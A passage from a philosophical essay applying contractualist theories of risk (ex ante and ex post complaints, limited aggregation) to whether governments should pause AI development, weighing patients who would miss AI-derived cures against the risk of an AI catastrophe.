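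### The last year of a pause

These figures also show why a long pause has difficulty passing the decomposition test. In the pause that did best, the risk falls from 30% to 5%. Suppose it falls by five percentage points a year. At the start, the young man has the stronger complaint, so the pause passes.

Four years later the risk is 10%, and the government must decide whether to enforce the final year. Someone with 55 years left at that point gains 3.8 expected years from waiting, but a patient with five and a half years left loses 17.7, because she would live to get the cures after an immediate launch but not after another year's delay. The final year therefore fails the test, although the pause as a whole passed when it began. A government that followed the test would have to end the pause early, and if people expected it to do so, the full five-year pause was never really available.

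A defender of the pause can reply that doctors rarely know so precisely when someone will die. If the patient had only a 20% chance of dying within that one-year gap, she would lose at most about 3.5 expected years from waiting, slightly less than the young man would gain.

Uncertainty about a person's health also matters for the whole pause. On the original figures, the pause gives 2.2 more expected years to a healthy woman who has a 5% chance of having only eight years left and a 95% chance of having 40. She therefore has no ex ante complaint against it, even if she later becomes one of its victims. The government could justify the pause to her family the way Frick would justify Vaccine 2 to Ann's parents.

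She would prefer an immediate launch only if her chance of having eight years left were above about 16%, and her complaint would be stronger than the young man's only if that chance were above about 35%. Some people with slow, fatal illnesses probably face odds like those. So there may well be a strong ex ante complaint against the pause, but only from people who are already ill.

### Known patients and unknown victims

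Giving more weight to people whose fate is predictable can have disturbing results. Suppose two missiles are circling the Earth and you can shoot down only one. The first will kill a man standing alone in a field. The second will kill 1,000 of the billion people who live in large cities, but nobody can tell which 1,000. The man faces certain death, while each city dweller faces a one-in-a-million chance of it. On this view, his complaint is far stronger than any of theirs, so you should save him and let 1,000 people die, and you should do the same even if the second missile will kill a million.

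Frick defends a less extreme version of this preference with a case that Rüger describes. A miner is trapped underground and will die without a costly rescue. Spending the same money on mine safety could cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. If only one other miner worked there, the trapped man would clearly have the stronger claim. Frick argues that adding 99 more people with the same modest claim does not strengthen anyone's claim, so the money should still go to the rescue.

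Rüger replies that this argument favours the trapped miner because he has more to lose, not because we know who he is, so it gives no general reason to prefer identified people to unidentified ones. Frick himself thinks the argument goes too far when there are 1,000 other miners and the rescue would lead to 20 deaths on average. In such cases he would let other principles, including concern for people's overall wellbeing, outweigh the contractualist comparison. Rüger finds this ad hoc. He doubts that contractualism is worth much on its own if its defenders can appeal to overall wellbeing whenever it has an awkward implication, and he adds that ex post contractualists could make the same appeal.

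John (2014) draws a milder conclusion in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. He thinks that the ex ante measure matches our intuitions in many cases of preventive medicine and captures something any ethics of risk should consider, but that it may not be a complete ethics of risk.

A newer defence of giving some victims priority uses the ex post measure. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines that you must either aim a revolver with one round in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The chance of killing a person is the same, but Zameska thinks you should destroy the box. Contractualists owe justification to actual people. If you fire the revolver instead and the box is empty, you have endangered a real person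 without protecting anyone.

Zameska concedes that the same reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it might hold 100 people, and treats this as a familiar problem with refusing to add up complaints. In any case, the argument doesn't support saving the man in the field, because it favours people who certainly exist over people who may not, and the 1,000 city dwellers certainly exist. Likewise, a healthy person who will fall ill next year exists just as certainly as a patient who already has a diagnosis.

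Anyone who would shoot down the second missile has a reason to be uneasy about the worked example, in which one patient with a clear prognosis outweighs billions of people who would each gain a few years from a pause. One important difference, though, is that the second missile is certain to kill 1,000 people, while an AI launch with a 10% risk will most likely kill nobody.

### Rüger's glass boxes

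Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante measure brings back the aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. You must tell him to shoot either at the 25 thick boxes or at the ordinary one, and if you refuse he will kill everyone. The thick glass stops bullets but splinters, which would disfigure the 25 people inside and lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. The ordinary glass doesn't stop bullets, so the person behind it would die.

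If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her. Nobody's disfigurement compares with her death, and you may not add up 25 disfigurements. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so each one's expected wellbeing is

Shoot at the 25: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) = 9.52

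Shoot at the one: (25/26 × 10) + (1/26 × 0) = 9.62

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the ordinary box, so on the ex ante measure you should let him do it. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should matter, since somebody will still die so that 25 others can avoid a relatively minor injury.

The ex ante measure's answer depends on the number of hostages. With 20, it would favour saving the person in the ordinary box. With 21, the two options would tie, and with 22 or more, it would favour letting that person die. Yet the injuries are the same whatever the number. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's observation that when two people in a room have toothache, nobody feels twice the pain.

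Frick describes his method as counting the numbers without aggregating. Nobody adds one hostage's injury to another's. Each hostage considers only her own chance of dying, which falls as the number of hostages rises. This describes the calculation accurately and answers the charge that the ex ante measure adds up harms directly. But it would be little comfort to the person in the ordinary box, who is already there and gains nothing from extra hostages elsewhere.

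A larger population weakens individual complaints against an AI pause, but not those against AI risk. Suppose a rare disease will kill 1,000 people during a pause who would otherwise get a cure, and nobody can tell who they are. In a population of a million, each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of being among them. In a population of eight billion, the chance is one in eight million, so the ex ante complaint almost disappears, although just as many people die. An AI catastrophe is a correlated risk, so a larger population doesn't improve anyone's chance of surviving it. If Rüger is right, the ex ante measure understates the complaints of people who will die during a pause but don't know it yet.

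### Whose prospects?

A person's prospects can also depend on how we describe her. Rüger imagines another vaccine, which protects 999,000 children completely but does nothing for 1,000 with an unusual genotype. If the doctors know who those children are, each of them has a complaint based on certain death, so the doctors should use Vaccine 1 instead. If the doctors have tested every child but a computer failure has erased the names, each child's chance of dying is 0.1% as far as anyone knows, and the doctors may use the vaccine.

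The same children die in either case, and Rüger thinks losing the names shouldn't matter. Frick accepts a similar result when a test exists but is very expensive. He thinks the doctors can tell each child that there are reasonable limits on what they can spend to learn more about her, and that the vaccine will very probably help her.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, also defends an ex ante measure but thinks it shouldn't matter to contractualists whether we know a victim's name. He discusses a case called Dust, in which a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States. The government can contain the pathogen in two ways. One will cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose a leg. The other will release dust over California and kill exactly one of its 40 million people, someone with a particular genetic predisposition.

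As far as anyone knows, Charlotte Williams, who lives in California, has a one in 40 million chance of dying, which seems too small to outweigh the certain loss of a leg. But "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" also refers to a particular person, who is certain to die. If Charlotte Williams is that person, her complaint is either trivial or overwhelming, depending on which description we use.

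Steuwer thinks the government should use the description that mentions the predisposition, because it contains the information that matters morally. Contractualists ask whether a policy is justifiable to someone, and the answer doesn't depend on whether officials know her name. He supports this with the example of a doctor who has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, with different diseases. She doesn't know who has which disease. She must give both the same treatment, and whichever treatment she chooses will help one and harm the other. She knows that their interests conflict, and Steuwer thinks she would be deceiving herself if she ignored this and treated their prospects as identical because each has a 50% chance of having either disease.

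Suppose that instead of dust, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick one Californian to die, truly at random, after the government has decided. Before the wheel spins, nobody is certain to die, under any description, so Steuwer would let the government use the wheel to save Bob Johnson's leg, though he would forbid the dust.

James handles missing information differently, by asking what the decision-maker is in a position to know. A driver can ignore the tiny risk of killing someone on one trip to the shops, but a regulator who can see the pattern over thousands of trips may have to take the same risk into account. The victim can then object that the regulator was in a position to know that somebody in her situation would probably get hurt. A government that pauses AI is more like the regulator, because it can predict that some patients will die during the delay even if it can't say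 who they are.

Steuwer's view would strengthen many of those patients' complaints. Some people who feel healthy may already have a tumour or a genetic mutation that will kill them in eight years. Each has only a small chance of dying during the delay when described by name, but is almost certain to die during it when described as someone with that tumour or mutation. Under the second description, each would have nearly the full 17.35-year complaint today if the cures were certain. Others will fall ill because of random events that haven't happened yet. They resemble the Californians under the roulette wheel, and their complaints remain small.

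The young man's complaint doesn't grow in the same way. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone, so a better description of the victims wouldn't single anyone out. We are uncertain about whether people will die, not about which people will. It may already be settled whether the methods companies now use are safe, in which case his true risk is either zero or 100%. But Steuwer's rule deals with victims we can't identify, and a government couldn't use it to find out which it is.

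## Complaints measured by who is harmed in the end

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon compared moral principles by imagining people who had already lived under them and could object to what each principle had done to them. If a principle had led to a woman's death, her complaint was not reduced because she had once been very unlikely to die. This is the original ex post measure. It gives a stronger complaint to people who have little or none under the ex ante measure, such as a woman who feels healthy when governments pause AI and falls ill a few years later.

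Sophia Reibetanz defended this measure in 1998 with a case called the Unexploded Mine, which Suikkanen retells. A hundred labourers are about to till a field with a mine buried somewhere in it. One of them is certain to hit it unless you go out first with a detector that only you can operate. You are weak and the weather is bad, so you will catch pneumonia if you go. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as your pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being injured, which is only a tenth as bad as pneumonia, so on the ex ante measure you don't have to go. Reibetanz thinks you do. You know that one labourer will be badly hurt if you stay, and she sees no reason to treat his complaint as weaker just because you don't know who he is.

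### Deciding as if you knew

In 2009 an American task force on preventive medicine advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that for each woman the expected harms of testing slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet routine screening would have greatly helped the women who had cancer and didn't know it.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, use a simpler case to argue that such reasoning can be a mistake. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them, and she can make only one of two medicines. One leaves both boys with considerably impaired sight, which is worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The other leaves one boy with full sight and the other with a severe impairment worth 0.65, and each boy has an even chance of being the lucky one. The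 prospect it offers each of them is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825

so the risky medicine is slightly better for both boys ex ante. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the equal one. If she knew that Bill would be the unlucky boy, she would side with Bill, because they assume that helping the worse-off child matters more here than a slightly larger total. If she knew it would be Adam, she would side with Adam. She would choose the equal medicine whichever name she learned, so she may as well choose it without learning either.

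They add that the argument implies nothing when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, which limits its use for AI. Suppose a government knew that AI was safe and that cures were coming. A strict contractualist government would side with the patients who would miss the cures under a pause, so it should do the same before it knows who they are. But it doesn't know that AI is safe. If it learned that an immediate launch would kill everyone, it would choose the pause. Since full information could lead to either policy, the argument doesn't settle how the government should weigh the patients against the chance of a catastrophe.

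### Counting a possible loss in full

Ex post contractualists have difficulty with harms that may never happen. People have to decide before the outcome is known, so they need a rule for complaints that may never arise. The simplest rule is to count every possible victim's loss in full.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates this with a new flight path that would make many journeys much shorter but cross a remote island. The island's one inhabitant would run a tiny risk of being crushed by a falling plane. If his death counts in full, however unlikely it is, it outweighs any passenger's convenience, and the airline must not use the route. Scanlon tried to avoid results like this by requiring only reasonable precautions against harm, though that leaves open which precautions are reasonable.

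Reibetanz would count a loss in full only when somebody is certain to suffer it. Steuwer objects that this gives absurd importance to remote possibilities. If a coin toss will harm Bill on heads and Adam on tails, somebody is certain to be harmed, so that person's complaint counts in full. But if there is a remote chance that the coin will land on its edge and harm nobody, harm is no longer certain and the complaint no longer counts in full, even though nothing that matters has changed.

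In *Risking life and limb*, Otsuka (2015) discounts harms by their improbability, which removes the sudden jump. The earlier California case, in which a government can save Bob Johnson's leg only by endangering 40 million Californians, shows how this works. In the version already described, a roulette wheel in the sky kills exactly one of them. Otsuka also imagines a gun pointed at each Californian, where each gun has an independent one in 40 million chance of firing. Steuwer adds a version in which a gas has a one in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in the state.

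| | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest discounted ex post complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 100% | A death in full |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 63% | 63% of a death |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 1 in 40 million | One 40-millionth of a death |

The guns also create weaker complaints, because there is a 26% chance that at least two people die and an 8% chance that at least three do. With the gas, all 40 million complaints are equally tiny. Each Californian's prospects are the same in all three cases, so on an ordinary ex ante measure the government may save the leg in each. Ex post contractualists would forbid the wheel and probably the guns, but they have to allow the gas, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

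Steuwer thinks this should embarrass them, since they usually accuse ex ante contractualists of neglecting unidentified victims. The gas case is also the most like an AI catastrophe of the three. When either everyone dies or no one does, knowing that someone will die is no different from knowing that a particular person will, so the two measures give the same result.

### Ten patients or AI research

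Curran applies this reasoning directly to AI in a case called Catastrophic Risk. A philanthropist, Arthur, can pay for treatment that is almost certain to save ten patients, who will otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in their lifetimes, and his money would halve it. The research would save, in expectation,

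100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 people

which is 40 more than the treatment.

But there is no possible outcome in which Arthur saves 50 people. Either the catastrophe happens and 100 million people die, or it doesn't and nobody dies. Each of the 100 million has an ex post complaint of death against the treatment, but Curran discounts it by 99.99995% because the research changes the chance of that death by only 0.00005 percentage points. For someone with 40 years left, the discounted complaint amounts to about ten minutes of life. Each patient's complaint against the research amounts to almost an entire life, so in a pairwise comparison the patients have the stronger complaint on both measures.

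The answer changes if the risks are independent. About 100 people would then die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could truthfully tell the ten patients that he was letting them die because he expected to save 50 others. In the original case he can't say this, because he is almost certain that if he treats the patients, nobody will die as a result. Curran concludes that an expected number of deaths has no moral importance of its own. It matters when we can infer from it what is likely to happen, and in Catastrophic Risk we can't.

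Many people will find this hard to accept. Curran admits in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that similar reasoning seems to stop a government from protecting a city against a volcano. Francis rejects the conclusion in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024). In his example, 100 Texans face certain death and eight million New Yorkers face a one in 10,000 chance of all being killed, which is 800 expected deaths. The most popular versions of both measures imply that we should save the Texans, but he thinks we should save the New Yorkers. His solution requires adding up the claims of different people, which a strict contractualist can't do. He suggests that Otsuka might agree with him about the New Yorkers, since Otsuka has written that the expected number of victims is what matters, though Otsuka was discussing cases where some harm was likely.

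Our view of Arthur's choice doesn't settle the choice about a pause, because the strength of a complaint depends on how far a policy *changes* the probability of harm. Curran stresses this in reply to the objection that real catastrophic risks are higher than one in a million. If a policy barely reduces a high risk, the complaints in its favour are still weak. But a pause might reduce the risk a great deal. If it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, the change would be 100,000 times as large as the one Arthur can buy, and worth two years to someone with 40 years left, even without any cures. If it lowered a 1% risk by a tenth, the same person would gain about 15 days. Anyone who dismisses a pause on Curran's grounds has to believe that it would reduce the risk very little.

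### Delay victims nobody can name

The figures from the worked example can also illustrate how the choice of measure affects our assessment of a pause: a 10% risk now, a 5% risk after a five-year pause, and cures that arrive five years after a safe launch and add 20 years to each life. Suppose everyone on Earth is in the position of the example's healthy woman, with a 5% chance of having only eight years left without AI and a 95% chance of having 40.

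Ex ante, everyone gains 2.2 years from the pause, so nobody has a complaint against it. But among eight billion people, about 400 million will turn out to have eight years left. With a pause, they will die before the cures arrive, and each loses 17.35 years, after allowing for the chance that an immediate launch would have killed them. People who turn out to have 40 years left gain 3.25 years from the pause.

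| Measure | Strongest complaint against the pause | Strongest complaint against launching now |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | None | 2.2 years |
| Ex post, discounted | 17.35 years | 3.25 years |
| Ex post, in full | 20 years | 60 years |

The complaint against the pause rises from nothing under the ex ante measure to more than 17 years under the discounted ex post one. The complaint against launching rises by only about one year, because the average no longer includes the unlucky patients. The danger of the catastrophe itself counts the same under both measures. In effect, the ex post measure gives a patient without a diagnosis the complaint she would have had ex ante with one. The two measures therefore give very different assessments of a pause when most of its future victims still feel well.

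These figures assume that the cures are certain if AI doesn't kill everyone. In reality AI might find no cures for anyone, and then the pause would have no victims, so the complaints of delay victims need a discount too. Suppose the chance of the cures is 50% instead. The pause then has a 45% chance of having any victims, while an immediate launch has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that the pause would have prevented. Neither group of victims is certain to exist, but delay victims are nine times as likely to.

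Let q be the chance that AI produces the cures if it is safe. On the discounted ex post measure, the complaint against the pause is 18q − 0.65 years and the complaint against launching is 2.25 + q years. The delay victims have the stronger complaint if q is above about 17%, and the catastrophe victims do if it is below. The ex ante measure favours the pause however likely the cures are. So both measures favour a pause if AI is unlikely to produce the cures, but they disagree if it is likely to, as it may be for some diseases, though perhaps not for ageing.

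On Reibetanz's own version, nobody's loss counts in full, because it is not certain that the delay will harm anyone. If she then judges complaints by each person's prospects, she has to accept the pause even when the cures are 99% likely, and the 400 million patients without a diagnosis are again overlooked.

Otsuka's discounting also has the awkward consequence that a state may be forbidden to do something for its people that its counties may do separately. In Steuwer's example, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger. A chemical can prevent this, but it gives each person an independent one in 40 million risk of death. If the state government releases the chemical, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. Death is much worse than losing a finger, so the state may not release it. If each county decides for itself, Santa Barbara, with about 450,000 people, has only a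 1% chance of a death and may go ahead. The other counties could reason in the same way if they were small enough, and everybody in the state would then get the chemical.

A pause could produce the same oddity. Suppose again that a rare disease kills one in eight million people while they wait for a cure. An international treaty covering eight billion people would lead to about 1,000 deaths, and the strongest complaint against it would be a death, with no discount for how unlikely it was. If a country of 400,000 people paused alone, there would be only a 5% chance that any citizen died of the delay. Yet each person's risk is the same in both cases. An AI catastrophe doesn't create this problem, because its risk is correlated across people.

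The last row of the table shows what happens if losses count in full. A catastrophe victim who would have lived for 60 more years has a stronger complaint than a delay victim who loses 20, so the pause wins easily. It would win by the same margin even if it lowered the risk by only one in a billion. The same reasoning also supports a complaint against the pause, which might drive AI development into secret programmes and cause a catastrophe that an early launch would have avoided. However unlikely that is, a victim could lose 55 years (60 less the five years of the pause), so this complaint is almost as strong as the one against launching.

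The problem is worse if the choice is between launching AI and banning it forever. Someone with 40 years left could lose all 40 if AI is launched, but only the extra 20 its cures might have given him if it is banned, so a ban is required even if the danger is minute. If the cures might add 1,400 years, he could lose far more from the ban than from the launch, so launching is required even if AI will almost certainly kill him. Because this way of measuring complaints ignores probability altogether, it can't guide a decision about either policy.

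### Killing 97% of people

A footnote in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows readers to treat the probability of catastrophe as the expected *fraction* of humanity that dies. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that this footnote undermines Bostrom's case. In the now-or-never model, a 97% risk of death is just worth taking for people who would otherwise have 40 years left. If only the expected fraction matters, it should be equally acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain in order to give the other 3% very long lives:

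0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years

The critic thought that almost everyone would find this offer horrible and that the gamble on superintelligence is even worse. If 3% survive, they can have children and carry on much of what people value, but the gamble will most likely leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers matched. Random selection gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, which many people care about. The critic answered that Bostrom's more cautious models face the same objection with a smaller number. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, it can be best to launch while the risk is still 32%.

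Leaving aside people who might be born later, an ex ante contractualist can explain why the certain killing seems worse by pointing to how it would happen. Suppose a lottery picks the survivors and officials then kill everyone else. Before the draw, the plan raises each person's life expectancy by two years. Afterwards, the officials have to kill identifiable people whose prospects are now terrible, so the plan fails Frick's decomposition test. But this explanation works only if the plan has two steps. If a single injection killed a random 97% of those who received it and rejuvenated the rest, an ex ante contractualist would have to allow it.

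The ex post measure seems better suited to the case, since about 7.8 billion people are certain to die. But it gives the wrong answer if we measure complaints only by lost years. Each person killed loses 40 years, while each would-be survivor loses 1,360 if nobody is killed. Compared pairwise, the survivors have by far the stronger complaint, so the measure implies that the killing should go ahead.

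To avoid this, contractualists must look at more than the size of the loss. They could give priority to whoever ends up worst off, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do. Someone killed at 33 ends up much worse off than someone who misses the rejuvenation and dies at 73. Or they could hold that complaints against being killed are stronger than complaints against not being given extra years. Either view would explain why the certain killing is wrong, and giving priority to the worst off would do so without making the gamble equally wrong. In the gamble, everyone dies or everyone lives for centuries, so no one loses while others benefit.

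So the critic's argument doesn't work as it stands for a contractualist who counts only people now alive. To such a contractualist, the gamble is the less objectionable of the two offers. This is only weak support for the gamble, because at a 97% risk it barely breaks even, and small changes to how people value later years would make it a bad bet for everyone.

The case is relevant to a pause because, like the 97%, the victims of delay die while others enjoy the benefits. A woman who dies two years before a cure arrives is worse off than nearly everyone who lives to receive it. Giving priority to the worst off therefore strengthens her complaint if she is young, although someone killed at ten in an AI catastrophe would be even worse off.

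### The doomed and the unlucky

Steuwer wants contractualists to consider a person's *objective* chance of being harmed, not just what officials know about her. He calls people doomed if it is already settled when others act that they will be harmed, and luckless if they are harmed despite a real chance of escaping. He thinks the doomed have the stronger complaint, since nobody can tell them that they might have escaped.

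He illustrates this with a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, which the mathematician Anatol Rapoport passed on without vouching for it. Only one in four pilots survived their missions. If half the pilots had flown with extra bombs instead of fuel for the return flight, the other half could have stayed home, and the survival rate would have doubled to one in two. The base rejected this plan. Steuwer thinks it was right to do so, even if no pilot could have known whether his own plane carried the extra bombs, because the plan would have sent half of them to certain death. An ex post contractualist who counts expected deaths would have to approve of the plan.

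This is his reason for thinking that a doomed patient, whose genes are already certain to kill her during a pause, has a much stronger complaint than a luckless one, whose cancer will start with a later random mutation. Steuwer accepts that biology can matter in this way, and he draws the same distinction between a vaccine that kills through a genetic predisposition and one that kills through a random mutation.

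It is less clear whether an AI catastrophe is already settled. Steuwer compares a coin that nobody has tossed yet with one that has landed under someone's hand. As far as anybody knows, both have a 50% chance of showing heads, but only the untossed coin has an objective chance. A trained model seems more like the coin under the hand, since it may already have the aims that will lead it to turn on people, while a model that will be trained in 2030 still depends on choices that nobody has made.

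Steuwer's reply to the problem of determinism complicates this. If physics fixes every event in advance, there may seem to be no objective chances. He answers that the chances that matter are those at the level where people act. Nobody can choose the exact force of a coin flip, so the toss is chancy in the relevant sense even if physics determines how it lands. An executive who releases a model can't see what the billions of numbers inside it will make it do, which might make the release chancy too. But a doctor can't see a patient's genes either, and Steuwer treats genetic predispositions as settled.

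Even if the model's behaviour is already determined, a government that doesn't know how it will behave still has to rely on the evidence. With the figures above, Steuwer's measure therefore favours launching if likely cures would save people whose fatal illnesses are already determined. If most of the people who would die because of the delay will fall ill by chance, the measure favours the pause, as the ordinary ex ante measure does.

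### Complaining about the risk as well as the harm

Suikkanen starts from the ex post measure and adds a complaint about having been exposed to risk. He borrows an example in which Jones plays Russian roulette with a gun aimed at Smith. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object that Jones put him in danger. If it does, Smith can object to both his death and the danger, and a contractualist may add the two objections together because they belong to the same person.

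Suikkanen defends the risky vaccine in Mass Vaccination this way. A child given Vaccine 1 can object both to her paralysed leg and to having faced certain paralysis. A child who dies from Vaccine 2 can object both to her death and to having faced a 0.1% risk of it. If complaints about risk have enough weight, the paralysed child's combined complaint is stronger, and doctors may use Vaccine 2.

The weight is a problem because Suikkanen can adjust it, as he points out, to match whatever verdicts about such cases turn out to be correct. He counts this in his view's favour, but it means the view can't help someone who doesn't already know the verdict. When paralysis is certain to happen, the view also seems to count it twice, as a harm and as a 100% risk of the same harm.

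Suikkanen's view has one clear advantage over the plain ex post measure. If a company launches a dangerous system and everybody survives, people can still object to having lived under a 10% risk of death. But they would also have lived under a 5% risk after the pause, so part of the complaint remains under either policy. The delay victim can object to the years she lost and to the risk of missing a cure. If the launch goes well, her combined complaint is probably stronger than the complaints of people who were endangered but unharmed. If it kills everyone, each of them has lost far more than she would have. Suikkanen's view counts actual harms in full, however unlikely they were. With a small enough weight on risk, a pause therefore looks unjustified if the launch goes well and obviously right if it kills everyone, and the view gives a government no way to decide which outcome to plan for.

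Sune Holm, another defender of the ex post measure, makes fewer changes to it. He thinks Frick's comparison between Clara and the million children rests on a mistake. Frick, who rejects the measure, says its defenders have to base an unlucky child's complaint on the claim that if she had survived, another child would have died in her place. But the children's risks are independent, so her survival wouldn't have harmed anyone else. The same is true of most delay victims. If one cancer patient had recovered during a pause, no other patient would have died instead.

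Holm also answers the objection that the ex post measure would ban aviation and most other useful activities. Suikkanen reports his reply that these activities also save lives, so people would die with or without a ban. This supports the case for AI, because a ban on it would have victims too, but it supports the case for a pause just as much, because an early launch may also kill people. When people could die under either policy, the comparison depends on how probable each death is and how many years of life it would take away.

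Holm separates the wrongness of an action from the wrongness of a decision. An action is wrong because somebody dies of it, while a decision is judged by what people knew when they made it. Suppose governments pause AI on good evidence of danger, and it later emerges that the systems were safe and would have produced the cures. On Holm's distinction, the governments may have decided well and still have wronged the patients who died waiting. A company that launches despite a 10% risk may have made an indefensible decision even if nobody is hurt.

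## Whether the number of people on each side counts

In a pairwise comparison, the world's population is only a list from which to pick the strongest complaint. Most people who argue about AI add everybody up instead. Suppose a five-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, in a world of 8.2 billion people. In expectation it saves

8,200,000,000 × 0.05 = 410 million lives

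At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the number of people who die during the pause is

170,000 × 365 × 5 ≈ 310 million

Deaths during the pause count against it only if AI would have prevented them. Even if AI would have prevented all of them, the comparison here still favors the pause.

If the pause lowers the risk by only one percentage point, it saves 82 million lives in expectation. It then saves fewer lives than AI would have if AI would have prevented more than 82/310, or about 26%, of the deaths. That is a demanding condition. The experts who forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria expected rapid AI progress to prevent a little over a million of those deaths a year by 2050, which is less than 2% of the current 62 million deaths a year from all causes. To reach 26%, AI would have to prevent a large share of deaths from heart disease and cancer.

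Those 62 million are 0.76% of the world's population. So if AI would prevent every death, each year of a pause has to cut the risk by 0.76 points to break even, and if AI would prevent a quarter of them, by about 0.2 points. (Bostrom's own models make waiting look more expensive. They assume that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the real share.)

At his illustrative rate of safety progress, a two-year pause removes 19% of the risk. If the risk starts at 10%, the pause saves 156 million lives in expectation, more than the 124 million that would be lost even if AI could have prevented every death during the pause. If the risk starts at 1%, the pause saves about 16 million, which is fewer than would be lost if AI could have prevented more than 13% of those deaths. Both starting points are within the plausible range, so adding up the lives on each side doesn't settle whether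 to pause either.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can change the result in either direction. A catastrophe takes about 40 years from the average person, plus whatever AI's cures would have added. A delay victim loses only the years that a cure would have added. Let E be the number of years a cure adds and s the share of people AI would help. For a five-year pause that cuts the risk by one point, the losses in millions of years are

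Catastrophe: 82 × (40 + E × s)

Delay: 310 × E × s

The two are equal when s is about 14.4/E. If a cure adds 20 years, the pause loses only if AI would help more than 72% of people. If it adds 1,400 years, the pause loses if AI would help more than about 1%. If it adds fewer than about 14 years, the pause wins however many people AI would help. A cut of five points wins in all of these cases.

### Why contractualists resist adding

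A utilitarian could decide by adding up the benefits and harms on each side. Contractualists object to adding different people's complaints together, and Curran gives two reasons besides judgments about particular cases. One is the separateness of persons, an idea she traces to John Rawls and Robert Nozick. If a million people are each slightly late for work, nobody experiences a million delays, so a single huge complaint about all of them would belong to no one. The other reason, which comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, is respect. If someone is about to die, even weighing other people's sore throats against her life insults her.

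Both reasons are more persuasive about sore throats than about deaths. No single person would suffer all 310 million deaths, but each of those people would still die, and telling a dying woman that other people are dying too isn't obviously disrespectful.

Scanlon accepts that numbers matter in such cases. Suppose you can save either one stranger or two others. Pairwise, everyone's complaint is equally strong. If you simply saved the one, or tossed a coin, you would be acting as you might if only one person were on the other side. The additional person could object that his life had made no difference to your decision. Scanlon concludes that you should save the two. Kamm made a similar argument in 1993. Neither adds the complaints into a larger one, because the extra person only breaks a tie. (John Taurek, who started much of this debate in 1977, would have given each person an equal chance.)

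*If contractualism, then AMF*, an essay by the research group Rethink Priorities on whether to fund anti-malarial bed nets or the prevention of extinction, tries to extend this argument. In its example, you can save either Nora from death or a group of other people from permanent paraplegia. If the group has one member, you should save Nora. If it has two, the second can object to being ignored, so you should do something that reflects his presence, such as holding a lottery weighted heavily in Nora's favour. As the group grows, its chances should improve, until at some point you should save the group outright. But this last step doesn't follow, because the group's chances could rise with every new member and never reach 100%.

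If numbers break ties, the larger group wins when the complaints on each side are equal. Both policies may lead to deaths, but the complaints are not equal, because a death in a catastrophe may never happen, while a delay victim's death almost certainly will. Treating them as equal would favor the 8.2 billion people who could die in a catastrophe over the delay victims, who number at most 310 million, and would justify a pause even if it removed only a one-in-a-billion risk.

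Complaints discounted for probability are almost never exactly equal. In the worked example, if the cures are certain, a pause that halves a 30% risk gives the young man 12 years and takes 12.05 from the patient. Her complaint is stronger by 18 days, so a strict contractualist must launch, although nearly everyone else on Earth would gain from the pause. It seems absurd for 18 days to decide this. If we treat the two complaints as equal instead, the pause wins easily, but then we need to know how close two complaints must be before numbers count.

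### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation lets the number of people on each side count, but only when their complaints are serious enough. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits Kamm with first outlining the view and Alex Voorhoeve with working it out fully. Voorhoeve (2014) points out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that one person rather than spare any number of others a very minor harm. No simple rule for or against adding complaints together supports both judgments.

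His principle is called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim is the other side of a complaint: someone with a strong claim to help has a strong complaint if she doesn't get it. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out the steps:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would otherwise be.
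4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

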